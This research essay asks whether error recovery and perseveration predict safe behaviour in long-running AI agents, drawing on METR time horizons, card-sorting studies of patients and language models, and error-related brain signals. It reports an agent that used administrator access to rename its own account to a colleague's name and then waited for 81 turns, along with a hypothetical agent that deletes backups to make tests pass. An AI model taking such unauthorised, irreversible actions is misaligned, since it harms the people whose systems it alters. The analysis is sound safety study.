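# Perseveration and error recovery as predictors of safe long-running AI agents

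## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as commands or tool calls, and reading their results. Any agent that works for hours will make mistakes, and agents differ in what they do next. Error recovery means getting from a wrong state back to one from which the agent can still complete the task. Perseveration means continuing with a response or strategy after feedback has shown that it no longer works. If good recovery in testing predicted safe behaviour over long runs with little supervision, developers could use poor recovery as a warning sign that is easy to measure. The idea is plausible, though there are reasons to doubt it.

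*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent did not recover from any of its errors. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It had logged into the chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to change the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

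Wang and colleagues at Villanova University took this run from the published logs of a 2025 benchmark as an illustration. A single run doesn't show how often agents behave like this, and a current model might not do it at all. But this one is short enough to follow step by step, and it contains most of the ideas needed later.

The harness is the software that runs the model's tools, builds the context the model reads, and decides when a run ends. A trajectory is the full log of one run, with the agent's thoughts, actions and observations in order. In the Villanova example, the trajectory has 201 events, 98 of them actions by the agent. A harness can supply recovery that the model lacks. One that interrupted after ten identical actions would have shortened the wait with no change to the model, so any recovery score measures the model and harness together.

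A long run is a task whose outcome depends on many linked steps, usually with little human supervision. How the steps depend on each other matters more than how many there are. Wang and colleagues note that the agent in their example took many turns but made only two changes to anything outside itself, the new name and the misdirected message, which caused the damage. They also distinguish the number of operations a task requires from the number a run takes, because repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. This complicates any study of long runs, since poor recovery may be part of the reason a run is long.

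### How long agents now work alone

The usual measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators time skilled people on each task, run the agent on it six times, fit a curve that predicts success from human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%.

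*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a frontier model, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than the exact hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's earlier analysis and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

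The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so METR explicitly rejects the conclusion that one can leave such an agent alone for 27 hours. Half the attempts at the horizon also fail, and the horizon does not measure what the agent did to its surroundings in those attempts, which is what bears on safety.

Figures from real work are lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents inside OpenAI finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The rate ranged from 79% for checking on training runs to 25% for complex inference coding. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents do in practice. Naam extrapolated a benchmark horizon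 of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which METR did not measure, and put it at 133 times OpenAI's central internal estimate, which is therefore about twelve minutes. That estimate is consistent with the 46% completion rate because 80% success is a much stricter requirement.

In METR's November update, models also did worse on work that calls for judgement than on checkable tasks. METR staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding that a plan has failed often takes this kind of judgement, because no test shows the failure. A long time horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will know when to give up.

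### The recovery loop

Recovery is several abilities, and an agent can have some of them without the rest. The steps run roughly as follows.

1. Act: run a command, send a message, edit a file.
2. Notice an error: register that a step was wrong, whether unaided or because the environment reported a fault.
3. Judge its cause: a slip in one command, a false belief, a bad plan, or a fault outside the agent's control.
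4. Give up the strategy, if the cause rules it out.
5. Repair the damage, in the agent's own working beliefs and in the outside world, and go back to acting.
6. Otherwise, stop and report: end the run and tell someone what state things are in.

Some errors, such as a mistyped command, need only a correction rather than the whole loop. Here, "notice" and "judge" refer only to what an agent's outputs and actions show, not to any experience it may have.

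According to Wang and colleagues, the waiting agent went wrong when it chose to rename an account when it could have searched the staff directory. Two of the results it received showed evidence of the mistake, but nothing in the trajectory suggests that the agent noticed either. It falsely believed that it had asked Alex, and every later turn depended on that belief.

Given the agent's belief, waiting was reasonable for a while, since colleagues are often slow to answer. Silence is equally consistent with a slow colleague and a misdirected message, so judging the cause is a separate step from noticing that something is wrong. Checking the name at the top of the conversation might have settled the matter in one action, but the agent never did. It drew no conclusion about the cause, kept its strategy for 81 turns and never asked a human for help.

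The agent also failed to repair the damage, and probably would have failed even if it had found the right colleague. Resending the question would have rescued the task but left the account under the wrong name. Wang and colleagues add that restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have undone the renaming, because the chat system stored the change. An agent can therefore fully recover its task without repairing the damage it caused.

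The 81 turns count as perseveration under the definition above, since the evidence was available and the agent carried on. The word comes from neurology, where it describes patients, often with frontal-lobe damage, who keep repeating a word, gesture or response after the occasion for it has passed. Clinicians measure it with card-sorting tests in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Applied to an agent, the term describes a pattern in a log and doesn't imply that agents and patients share a mechanism. It covers both agents that take in the evidence and continue anyway and agents that never take it in. These two faults need different remedies, though they can look alike in the logs. Wang and colleagues found both when they annotated 95 other failed runs.

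### Safe operation is separate from success

Safe operation means running without unauthorised or irreversible harmful acts, whether or not the agent completes the task. Wang and colleagues make this distinction exact by writing a task as $S = (G, I, A, B)$, where $G$ is the test for whether the goal has been reached, $I$ is the conditions that must stay true throughout, $A$ is the actions the agent has authority to take, and $B$ is its budget. Completion requires only that $G$ holds at the end. Policy-compliant completion, as they call it, also requires every action to fall within $A$ and every condition in $I$ to hold where it applies. An agent may instead reach a safe termination by declining the task or handing it over in a way that the specification allows.

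From here on, "safe operation" means meeting the demands on $A$ and $I$, regardless of $G$. Irreversible harm counts as unsafe even when the agent technically had permission, because people often grant broader permissions than they mean to.

An agent can complete a task unsafely or fail at it safely. Suppose an agent has to get a failing set of software tests to pass overnight. The disk is full, so it deletes a folder of old backups to make room. By morning every test passes, but the backups are permanently lost. Now suppose another agent has to move a customer database to a new server and finds that its account lacks a permission it needs. It tries the documented alternative, which also fails. It then undoes its partial changes, writes down what is missing and stops, leaving the move unfinished but causing no harm.

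The Villanova run failed on both counts, but it was already unsafe before any of the waiting began, because the agent had renamed the account and its authorised actions did not include changes to the user directory. The 81 turns of perseveration that followed wasted time and did no further damage. Perfect recovery afterwards could have shortened the harm by restoring the name, but the renaming would still have been unauthorised.

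Better recovery could in principle make an agent more dangerous, depending on what it turns to after giving up on an approach. An agent that merely waits is useless but fairly harmless, while one that responds to every obstacle by trying something new will rarely perseverate but may eventually try something forbidden. The renaming looks like improvisation by an agent that had not found the ordinary way to reach Alex.

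### Three strengths of the claim

"Recovery predicts safety" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence. Here, $H$ is the event that a run contains an unauthorised or irreversible harmful act, $R$ is a score of how well the agent recovers, and $C$ is a score of its general ability.

The association claim is that agents that recover better from errors are less likely to cause harm, so $P(H \mid R)$, the chance of harm given the recovery score, falls as $R$ rises. To test it, researchers would score recovery and harm on the same set of agents and see whether the scores move together. They have to measure the two separately, because counting a run as "recovered" only when the agent also stayed within the rules would build the correlation into the definition. They also have to adjust for opportunity, because an agent that rarely errs has few chances to recover, and an agent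 in a sealed test environment has few chances to do harm. None of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated changed a shared or third-party system, so researchers can learn a lot about recovery from logs like those, but not whether it is associated with harm to such systems.

The prediction claim, that recovery predicts safety better than general ability does, is stronger. More capable models may well recover better and also follow instructions better, misread fewer commands and need fewer workarounds. Recovery could then correlate with safety only because both depend on ability. To support the claim, a recovery score would have to forecast harm better than an ability score, such as the time horizon, in agents or tasks not used to build the forecast. At the very least, the probability of harm, $P(H \mid R, C)$, should still fall as recovery $R$ rises among agents of equal ability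 $C$.

That test is hard to run across models because there are few of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed METR's horizons from data covering 228 tasks but only 26 AIs, which makes it hard to separate two scores that probably rise together. Comparing repeated runs of one agent on one task avoids part of the problem. METR reports that on tasks taking an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. On the mixed tasks, ability and difficulty are the same from run to run, so researchers could ask whether the runs with better recovery were also safer. But a finding about runs might not apply to recovery as a stable trait of an agent.

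The intervention claim is that improving recovery makes agents safer. It concerns $P(H \mid \mathrm{do}(R))$, the chance of harm when someone deliberately changes $R$, rather than the chance of harm in agents observed to have a high $R$. Testing it requires an experiment in which researchers improve one model's recovery through training, instructions or the harness, randomly assign runs to the changed and unchanged versions, and count harmful acts in each. They would also have to report completed tasks, since a change that makes an agent stop at the first difficulty will reduce harm by reducing activity. Better recovery could also increase harm, because an agent that recovers well keeps going for longer and takes more actions, any of which could be harmful.

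Reading old logs cannot replace that experiment. Wang and colleagues judged from the log of each failed run which safeguards would have reached the fault. They state that these are judgements about the logs, and they did not rerun the agents with the safeguards in place.

The intervention claim could be true even if the prediction claim is false. If all current models recovered about equally badly, recovery scores would predict almost nothing, but a fix that improved recovery in all of them might still prevent a good deal of harm. Conversely, good recovery might predict safety well only because it is a reliable sign of careful training in general, in which case training for recovery alone would raise scores without making models safer.

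## Failure to change strategy in card-sorting tests: patients and language models

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is the best-known measure of perseveration in people, and researchers now give it to language models too. It mainly tests one step of the recovery loop, which is giving up a failed strategy. Some patients with brain damage fail at this step even though they understand the task and hear every piece of feedback, and an agent could fail in the same way.

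### How the test works

David Grant and Esta Berg published the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in 1948. The examiner lays out four key cards, which show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. According to *Multiple Levels of Control Processes for Wisconsin Card Sorts*, the person works through two packs of 64 cards, matching each card to a key card and hearing only "right" or "wrong". The examiner never states the rule, which is to match by colour, shape or number.

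*Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Gläscher, Adolphs and Tranel, 2019) describes the standard procedure. The sorting rule changes without warning after ten correct answers in a row. The test ends when the person completes six such runs, which clinicians call categories, or uses up the cards.

The table below shows the scores for an invented sequence of eight cards. The person has just sorted ten cards correctly by colour, and the examiner has switched the rule to shape without saying so.

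| | Card to sort | Placed under | Rule used | Examiner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | three red circles | one red triangle | colour | wrong | unavoidable error |
| 2 | one blue star | four blue circles | colour | wrong | perseverative error |
| 3 | two yellow circles | two green stars | number | wrong | non-perseverative error |
| 4 | four red crosses | three yellow crosses | shape | right | |
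| 5 | three green triangles | one red triangle | shape | right | |
| 6 | one yellow circle | four blue circles | shape | right | |
| 7 | three blue stars | two green stars | shape | right | |
| 8 | two blue triangles | two green stars | number | wrong | loss of set |

Nobody could have avoided the error on card 1, because nothing had yet shown that the rule was different. The error on card 2 is perseverative, because the person has heard "wrong" and still sorts by colour. Card 3 is also wrong, but number is a reasonable guess when colour has failed and two rules remain. A plain count of errors therefore doesn't separate perseveration from sensible searching. On card 8 the person abandons a rule that was working, which psychologists call a loss of set ("set" means the approach a person has settled into).

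In *A neurally plausible schema-theoretic approach to modelling cognitive dysfunction and neurophysiological markers*, Caso and Cooper (2020) add an "integration error", where a person responds to a "wrong" by switching to a rule that earlier feedback had already excluded. They suggest that people may perseverate because they ignore the feedback or can't suppress the old rule, lose set because they forget the current rule, and make integration errors because they forget which rules they have tried.

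Each card in the table is easy to score because it matches a different key card on each feature. Many cards in the full pack are ambiguous. Caso and Cooper give the example of a card with two blue circles, which matches one key card on number and another on both colour and shape. If the person picks the second key card, the examiner can't tell whether they were sorting by colour or shape. Some researchers therefore use only the 24 unambiguous cards.

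On cards 1 and 2 the person keeps the same rule but puts the cards in different places. Perseveration in this test means repeating a rule rather than a movement. In *Habits, Goals, and Behavioral Signs of Cognitive Perseveration on Wisconsin Card-Sorting Tasks*, Kopp, Al-Hafez and Steinke (2023) found that even university students with no reported cognitive or psychiatric problems made some perseverative errors. The students made fewer of them when the error would have meant choosing the same key card with the same button press as before, and more when the old rule led to a new key card. If agents are at all similar, software that looks for identical repeated actions will miss many of these errors, because an agent can keep a failing strategy while varying every command.

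### Milner's patients and the gap between knowing and doing

Brenda Milner, a psychologist at the Montreal Neurological Institute, made the test important in neurology. According to the history *Brenda Milner*, her interest came from research showing that monkeys, dogs and cats with frontal lesions did badly when experimenters suddenly changed a rule the animals had learned. Milner studied patients from whom surgeons had removed a defined piece of cortex, while most other researchers on the human frontal lobes were studying people with tumours, strokes or head injuries, where the damage has no clear boundary.

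In her 1963 study, Milner tested 71 patients before and after surgery for epilepsy, and 23 more whose surgery was long past. These numbers come from a Spanish-language poster that summarises the study under its original title, *Effects of Different Brain Lesions on Card Sorting*. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral frontal lobe, the upper outer part of the front of the brain, had difficulty with the test, and none got past the third round. Patients with damage further back did not have this difficulty. Results did not differ significantly between the two hemispheres. Milner had tested most of the patients before surgery, so low scores beforehand are unlikely to explain the difficulty.

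Clinical accounts from this period describe some frontal patients who could name the possible rules, or who remarked as they put a card down that it was wrong, and then sorted the next card the same way. These descriptions are weaker evidence than the scores, but they suggest that a person can notice an error and still keep the strategy that caused it. Similarly, frontal lobotomy patients in a later study became impaired on the test after the examiner told them the three possible rules, so knowing more about the task didn't help and may have hurt. Agents' logs show a similar gap between a stated diagnosis and the next action.

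Perseveration also takes several forms. Sandson and Albert proposed a division into three in 1984:

- **Stuck-in-set:** the person keeps to a category or approach after the task has moved on. Sandson and Albert linked this form to frontal damage.
- **Recurrent:** an earlier response comes back in answer to a later question. A patient correctly names a comb, names a key, and then calls a pen a comb. This is common in people with aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows damage to the left hemisphere.
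- **Continuous:** the person can't bring an action to an end, and for example goes on adding loops to a letter "m".

Card sorting measures only stuck-in-set perseveration. An agent that tries twelve versions of a hopeless plan looks stuck in set, and a good card-sorting score is mainly evidence about this kind of failure. An agent that prints the same line until it runs out of budget looks more like continuous perseveration, which a harness can easily catch.

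### What the damage changes

Milner's result shows that frontal surgery harms card sorting, but not which part of the process it harms. Gläscher and colleagues tried to find out by fitting a mathematical model to the choices of 328 patients, each with a single, stable area of brain damage. They say their sample was considerably larger than in any earlier lesion-mapping study of the test.

The model, which they took from earlier work by Bishara and colleagues, represents a person's current belief as three attention weights, one each for colour, shape and number. Call them $\mathbf{a}_t$ at card $t$. Let $\mathbf{m}_t$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the card shares with the chosen pile. The probability of choosing that pile is

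$$P = \frac{\mathbf{m}_t^{\top}\,\mathbf{a}_t^{\,d}}{\sum \mathbf{a}_t^{\,d}}$$

where $d$ is decision consistency, or how closely choices follow the weights. The feedback then produces a signal $\mathbf{s}_t$. After "right", the signal goes to the features that matched. After "wrong", it goes to the ones that did not. If $K$ is the set of features that receive the signal, the share of each feature $i$ in $K$ is

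$$s_i = \frac{a_i^{\,f}}{\sum_{j \in K} a_j^{\,f}}$$

and the other features get nothing. Here $f$ is attentional focusing, which controls how far the signal concentrates on the feature with the largest weight. Finally the weights move towards the signal:

$$\mathbf{a}_{t+1} \mid \text{right} = (1-r)\,\mathbf{a}_t + r\,\mathbf{s}_t, \qquad \mathbf{a}_{t+1} \mid \text{wrong} = (1-p)\,\mathbf{a}_t + p\,\mathbf{s}_t$$

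The parameters $r$ and $p$ are reward sensitivity and punishment sensitivity, where "punishment" means nothing worse than the word "wrong".

To see what $p$ does, suppose a person has a weight of 0.8 on colour and 0.1 on each of the others, sorts by colour, and hears "wrong". Take $d = f = 1$, so that the weight on colour is also the chance of sorting the next unambiguous card by colour. If $p = 0.9$, the weight drops to 0.08 and the person will almost certainly try something else. If $p = 0.1$, it drops only to 0.72, and the person has to hear "wrong" five times in a row before it falls below 0.5.

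Gläscher and colleagues estimated the four parameters for each patient, then tested at each point in the brain whether damage was associated with a change in any of them. Only punishment sensitivity showed a significant association. Low values were associated with damage in the right prefrontal cortex, from the dorsolateral part to the frontal pole, mostly in the white matter that connects these regions to others. The areas where damage was associated with perseverative errors overlapped heavily with these.

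The sample contained more damage on the right side than the left, which alone could have produced a right-sided result. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 239 patients chosen so that damage was spread evenly across the two sides of the prefrontal cortex, and got very similar maps. The finding also held, at a looser statistical threshold, after they adjusted for injury size and scores on other tests. The only other models they fit were simplified versions of this one, so a different set of parameters might explain the same choices equally well.

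Low punishment sensitivity, $p$, only partly explains why a patient fails to change strategy. The parameter describes how much the feedback changes the next choice, whatever happens in between. A patient who never took in the word "wrong" would have a low $p$, and so would a patient who said "that's wrong" aloud and carried on regardless. Any perseveration score calculated from an agent's actions alone will have the same limitation.

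### Is it a test of the frontal lobes?

Clinicians have long treated poor performance on the card-sorting test as a sign of frontal damage. The main objection is that people do badly on it for many other reasons. Gläscher and colleagues accept this, describing a consensus that the test is sensitive to frontal damage but not very specific to it. They cite studies in which frontal patients did no worse than patients with damage elsewhere, or did not do badly at all.

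Their own data also suggest this. The areas where damage was most strongly associated with perseverative errors included one in the right parietal lobe and one in the lingual gyrus, at the back of the brain. They also compared 13 patients with left posterior damage to 27 with right posterior damage. The two groups had almost identical profiles, which suggested that damage on either side can impair card sorting, though the groups were too small to be sure.

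Diseases that start outside the cortex have similar effects. In the data that Caso and Cooper modelled, people with Parkinson's disease, which affects the basal ganglia deep in the brain, made more perseverative errors and more set-loss errors than healthy people of the same age. Researchers who find a frontal effect disagree about which frontal region is responsible. Milner pointed to the dorsolateral region, others pointed to the medial frontal cortex, and one group found that patients with orbitofrontal damage made more set-loss errors but not more perseverative errors.

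The test is still useful as a measure of behaviour. A person who keeps sorting by colour after hearing "wrong" is perseverating, wherever the damage is. But a bad score alone doesn't show the cause, because card sorting also needs attention, memory and some ability to form abstract categories. The same problem applies to language models. A model may fail because it misread a card, lost track of the conversation, or took in everything and stayed with the old rule.

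### Language models on the test

Three sets of researchers have published quite different verdicts on how well language models do.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, found them far below people. They tested six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The cards were text descriptions, the instructions included an example of each rule and a warning that the rule would change, and each test ran for 102 cards. To make sure that the results didn't depend on one wording, the researchers repeated everything with 30 versions of the prompt.

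The models sorted 27–44% of cards correctly. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, and published norms for people are 70–80%. Between 31% and 50% of the models' answers were perseverative errors. People typically need about two cards to find a new rule, but these models did no better after many cards under a rule than after a few. Larger models weren't consistently better, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 39% and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 43%.

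The same six models could repeat lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. Forgetting the feedback is therefore unlikely to explain why the models failed at card sorting. They did not use the feedback even though it was in the conversation.

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a 64-card version of the test and compared them with 30 healthy adults. Each model took the test with images and with text descriptions of the cards, in each case both with and without an instruction to reason step by step. With text and reasoning, Claude completed an average of 5.0 categories, Gemini 4.8 and GPT-4o 4.6, out of a practical maximum of five, compared with 4.73 for the human participants.

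A model might do well simply because descriptions of such a famous test appear in its training data. To check this, Hao and colleagues wrote a version with the same logic in which the models sorted alien planetary systems by orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results hardly changed.

Their count of perseverative errors is

$$\mathrm{PE} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{r_i = r_{\text{prev}} \,\wedge\, r_i \neq r_{\text{current}}\}$$

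where $r_i$ is the rule the model used on card $i$, and $r_{\text{prev}}$ and $r_{\text{current}}$ are the previous and current correct rules. As written, this includes the first card after each change, when nobody can know that the rule is different. Claude's average of 6.3 errors and the human average of 6.87 may therefore contain about five that were unavoidable, and both are close to the best possible performance.

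A low count of perseverative errors isn't always a good sign, though, because an agent that acts at random can also make few of them. When Gemini had to answer from images without reasoning, it hardly followed any rule, so it made only 1.7 perseverative errors per test but 40 errors of other kinds.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), the most recent of the three studies, introduced NeuroCognition, a benchmark that combines card sorting with tests of abstract patterns and spatial working memory. Across ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, performance was best on card sorting, and the researchers concluded that rule switching is relatively easy for current models.

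In their version, the rule changes after five right answers in a row. A model scores $5/g$ for each rule it completes, where $g$ is the number of cards it needed, and zero for each rule it doesn't complete. The final score is the average over all the rules. Even a perfect player usually can't score above $5/6$, or about 0.83, on a new rule, because it will normally get the first card after a change wrong. The harder version adds background colour as a fourth possible rule.

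Haznitrama and colleagues also report two error rates. Perseverative response is how often a model goes back to a rule that feedback has already excluded since the last change:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{E_t \neq \emptyset\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r_t \in E_t\}}{\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{E_t \neq \emptyset\}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of turns, $r_t$ is the rule the model follows at turn $t$, and $E_t$ is the set of rules that feedback has excluded by then. Only turns on which some rule has been excluded count, so this measure spares the unavoidable first error. Failure to maintain set is the error rate after a model has found the rule, which the researchers take to be after three right answers in a row:

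$$\mathrm{FMS} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T_{\text{post}}} \mathbf{1}\{y_t = 0\}}{|T_{\text{post}}|}$$

where $T_{\text{post}}$ is the set of turns after that point and $y_t = 0$ means that the answer was wrong.

In the invented sequence above, seven turns are eligible for PR (cards 2 to 8). The person uses an excluded rule on two of them, sorting by colour on card 2 and by number on card 8, although card 3 had ruled out number. PR is therefore $2/7$, or 0.29. The person has acquired the rule by card 6 and gets one of the next two cards wrong, so FMS is 0.5. Card 8 counts towards both rates, so one slip can look like two separate weaknesses. Hao and colleagues would not count it as a loss of set, because they require five right answers first.

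The best models scored about as well as people and close to the ceiling. The human baseline comes from 11 young adults, who averaged 0.782 when they had to remember earlier cards and 0.838 when they could see the whole history. The second figure is the fairer comparison because the models could also see the history. On the easier text version, GPT-5 scored 0.848 with no perseverative responses, while people with the history scored 0.859. On the harder text version, seven of the ten models scored between 0.75 and 0.83, while people with the history scored 0.825.

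The other models did much worse, so an average over all ten would describe few of them. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.23 on the easier text version and used an excluded rule on 73% of eligible turns. On images, the weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule, when they either drifted away from it or returned to one that had failed. GLM 4.5V scored 0.77 with three possible rules and only 0.31 with four.

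### Why the results disagree

The studies used different models and scores, but the conditions they share allow some comparison.

| Study | Conditions | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | text, no reasoning | 27–44% of cards correct | 70–80% |
| Hao and colleagues | text, no reasoning | 0.3–0.5 categories | 4.73 |
| Hao and colleagues | images, reasoning | 2.5–4.8 categories | 4.73 |
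| Hao and colleagues | text, reasoning | 4.6–5.0 categories | 4.73 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | easier text version, reasoning | score 0.23–0.85 | 0.86 with history |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | harder image version, reasoning | score 0.06–0.81 | 0.81 with history |

Most of the conflict comes from whether the models could write out their reasoning. Hao and colleagues' models failed about as badly as the open models when they had to answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed half a category on average and made 15.9 perseverative errors. With the same kind of cards, it completed all five categories when it could write out its reasoning. The first two studies therefore agree wherever their conditions match.

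De Langis and colleagues deliberately excluded reasoning because, they argue, people sort each card in about a second with little deliberation, so a model that reasons at length is doing a different task. The test is not traditionally timed, as Caso and Cooper note, which weakens this argument. The argument also matters less for agents, which usually write out some reasoning before they act. But reasoning does not guarantee success, since several models still failed when Haznitrama and colleagues allowed it throughout, with a limit on its length.

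**Model generation** also matters, though its effect is harder to isolate. When shown the cards as images, GPT-4o completed only half of the possible categories, even with reasoning. The later GPT-5 scored 0.82 on the easier image version, close to its result on text. The two studies scored the test differently, so the comparison is only a rough indication of progress. All the models in these studies have since been replaced by newer ones, and it would be surprising if the current best did worse.

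Images are much harder than text for many models. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.84 on the easier text version and 0.11 on the same task with pictures, and o4-mini fell from 0.79 to 0.35. People's scores fell very little. The models do worse partly because they misread the cards. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost always counted six cards in a picture of five. A model that has the right rule but miscounts the shapes will be marked incorrect and may abandon the rule. GPT-4o lost an established rule about once per test with images and about once in ten tests with text. In an agent that works from screenshots, misreading an image could easily be mistaken for inflexibility.

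Keeping the test history in context removes the need to remember it, which helped people a little. But the history also includes every "correct" from an old rule, and the model still sees these after the rule has changed. De Langis and colleagues found that accuracy fell in all six models as the conversation grew longer, and that the correlation between turn number and accuracy was −0.43 for the largest Qwen model. They did not test whether old feedback was the cause.

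Haznitrama and colleagues added automatic notes that listed the rule the model had used on each recent card and whether that rule was right. The notes tended to help, even though they contained little that the model couldn't have worked out from the conversation. The benefit was clearest on the harder image version, where the improvement just missed statistical significance ($p = 0.052$). A record of past failures may be more useful to a model when it is already organized into what was tried and what happened.

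### What a good score leaves open

A long run differs from card sorting in ways that make a pass hard to interpret.

All three studies told the models which features could matter, so a model that gave up on colour only had to try the next feature on a short list. An agent whose plan has failed usually has to think of another plan itself. Hao and colleagues found that even a small loss of guidance could matter. When they removed a sentence stating that the rule would never combine features, Gemini fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6 and GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, though Claude barely changed. Without that sentence, a model that is told "incorrect" can keep inventing more complicated versions of its old idea.

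Changing rules in a card-sorting test also wastes no earlier work, because no card depends on a previous one and a wrong choice leaves nothing to undo. But an agent that gives up an approach after three hours may have to discard most of its work and repair what it changed.

Stopping is also never the right response in this test. The NeuroCognition instructions say that there is always a true answer and that the model must carry on to the end. That's reasonable for a card test, but it means the test doesn't measure over-persistence, in which an agent continues after the evidence shows that it can't succeed without outside help. A model could switch rules perfectly and still never ask for help, since the test only requires it to choose between strategies when one of them is sure to work.

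There is little evidence that the score predicts performance even on other short tests. Haznitrama and colleagues compared it with a benchmark of how well models perform when a conversation switches tasks, and found a correlation of 0.24. With only ten models, the true figure could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. The comparison will also get harder as models improve, because perseveration rates can't rank models that all score zero. It is also unclear whether such tests predict people's behaviour in daily life.

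Failing a card-sorting test is more informative than passing one. If a model keeps returning to a rule that the feedback has ruled out, even when that feedback is immediate, accurate and about a single choice, there's little reason to expect it to do better when feedback is late or vague. Developers could reasonably use card sorting as a cheap way to catch a serious fault if they test the model with the same kind of input and the same amount of reasoning it will have when deployed.

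The largest difference is the feedback. The examiner says "wrong" after every wrong card, so the person or model never has to detect the error. The agent that waited 81 turns for a reply had no examiner, so it would have had to notice its mistake on its own before it could consider changing strategy.

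## How errors are noticed: signals in the brain and in language models

People often notice a slip before anyone points it out. A typist who hits the wrong key may reach for backspace without looking at the screen. Brain recordings show a response to errors like this within about a tenth of a second, and language models have internal activity that rises and falls with their apparent chances of success. During a long agent run, such a signal could replace the feedback that the examiner gives in a card-sorting test. But it helps only if it changes what the person or model does next, and sometimes it doesn't.

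### The error-related negativity

Psychologists study fast errors with tasks that are simple but hard to do at speed. In one version of the flanker task, a person sees a row of letters such as HHSHH and presses one key if the middle letter is H and another if it is S. The outer letters encourage the wrong response. The person knows the rule throughout, so nearly all errors are slips made in a hurry.

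Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (EEG) during the task. Unrelated activity hides the response to any single error, so researchers average the recordings from many errors (Holroyd and Coles, 2002). The average shows a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the scalp, called the error-related negativity (ERN). Michael Falkenstein's group in Germany reported it in 1990 and 1991, and William Gehring's group in the United States confirmed it in 1993. Gehring's group also found that the dip was larger when they asked people to put accuracy ahead of speed.

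According to *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, the ERN peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after the wrong response and seems to come from the posterior medial frontal cortex, near the midline of the brain. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* reports that it starts just after the muscles begin the wrong movement and before the finger completes it. The person has not yet seen any feedback on the screen, so the information about the error must come from inside the brain.

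The effect is small. *Right but Still Lousy*, a 2025 experiment with 24 people, found that the voltage around the moment of response averaged 1.5 microvolts for errors and 4.5 for correct responses. The "negativity" is this three-microvolt difference, so the voltage itself can stay above zero.

The ERN is not specific to errors. A smaller dip follows partial errors, in which the muscles for the wrong key twitch but the person presses the right one. Later studies found a similar dip after fully correct responses. *Performance monitoring and the medial prefrontal cortex* notes that people also produce an ERN when they watch someone else make an error.

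### Awareness and slowing after errors

A second signal, the error positivity (Pe), follows about 200 to 400 milliseconds after the error and is strongest further back on the scalp. Researchers associate it more closely with awareness of the error, meaning that the person can report having made it.

Evidence is mixed on whether the size of the ERN is related to people's awareness of their errors. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* lists several studies that found no relationship, while *Errare machinale est* cites others that did find one. In *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015) tested seven patients with damage to the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, part of the medial frontal region. The patients' rapid error monitoring was impaired, but they could still signal their own errors. This suggests that people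 can become aware of an error without a normal early signal, although the sample is too small to be conclusive.

The Pe isn't specific to errors either. *Right but Still Lousy* found a Pe after correct responses that led to a bad outcome, so the signal may reflect a broader judgement that something has gone badly.

People also tend to respond more slowly on the trial after an error, as Patrick Rabbitt reported in 1966. Some studies find that a larger ERN goes with more slowing, but *Performance Monitoring and Correct Response Significance in Conscientious Individuals* describes the relationship between the ERN and behaviour as still unclear. So the three effects may not form a chain in which the brain detects the error, the person becomes aware of it, and behaviour becomes more careful. The slowing may not even be a sign of care. Notebaert and colleagues showed in 2009 that when correct answers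 are rare, people slow down after those instead, which suggests that some of the slowing is a reaction to surprise.

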